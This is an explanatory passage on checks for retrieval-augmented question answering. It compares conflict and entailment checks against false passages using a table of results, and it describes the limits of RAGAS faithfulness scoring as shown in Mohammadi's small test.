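Setiawan tried two checks that compare the retrieved evidence with the model's memory. In both, the model gets the question again without the passages. If the model then abstains or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the original answer. Otherwise, the *conflict check* abstains if the answer from memory differs from the original. The *entailment check* uses a separate language model trained to recognise contradictions, and abstains if any passage contradicts the answer from memory. The table gives averages in per cent, with the instruction to abstain as the baseline.

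| Method | Answers given with a false passage | Answers given with good passages | Correct answers discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Conflict check | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Entailment check | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly with good passages under the plain instruction, so the plain instruction's figure in that column is zero.

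Each check prevents about two-thirds of the answers based on false passages, but also withholds many other answers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions retrieve a false passage and the rest retrieve good ones. The conflict check would prevent about 6 answers based on false passages and withhold about 450 others. The entailment check would prevent nearly as many such answers and withhold about 240 others. Some of the withheld answers would have been wrong anyway, but few operators would use either check unless errors were extremely harmful or false passages were much more common.

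The checks also depend on the model's memory, which retrieval is supposed to supplement. The smallest model abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, so the checks hardly changed its behaviour. If the model's memory contains the same wrong answer as the passage, neither check detects the error. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tests and suggests that future work look for agreement among passages or run a second, independent search.

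Another approach is to check each statement in the finished answer against the passages. RAGAS, a widely used set of measures, computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements that the passages support}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

RAGAS gives an answer a score of 0.75 if three of its four statements are supported. In Mohammadi's test on 20 answers, 15 contained an unsupported claim, but RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, and no other threshold separated those 15 from the other 5. It counted sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported, so correctly stating that information was missing lowered an answer's score. A grader instructed to accept such statements agreed with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20 answers.

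Even a perfect version of this check would only compare the answer with its source. If the passage names Anne Archer as the singer and the model repeats the name, the answer scores 1 whether or not the passage is correct.
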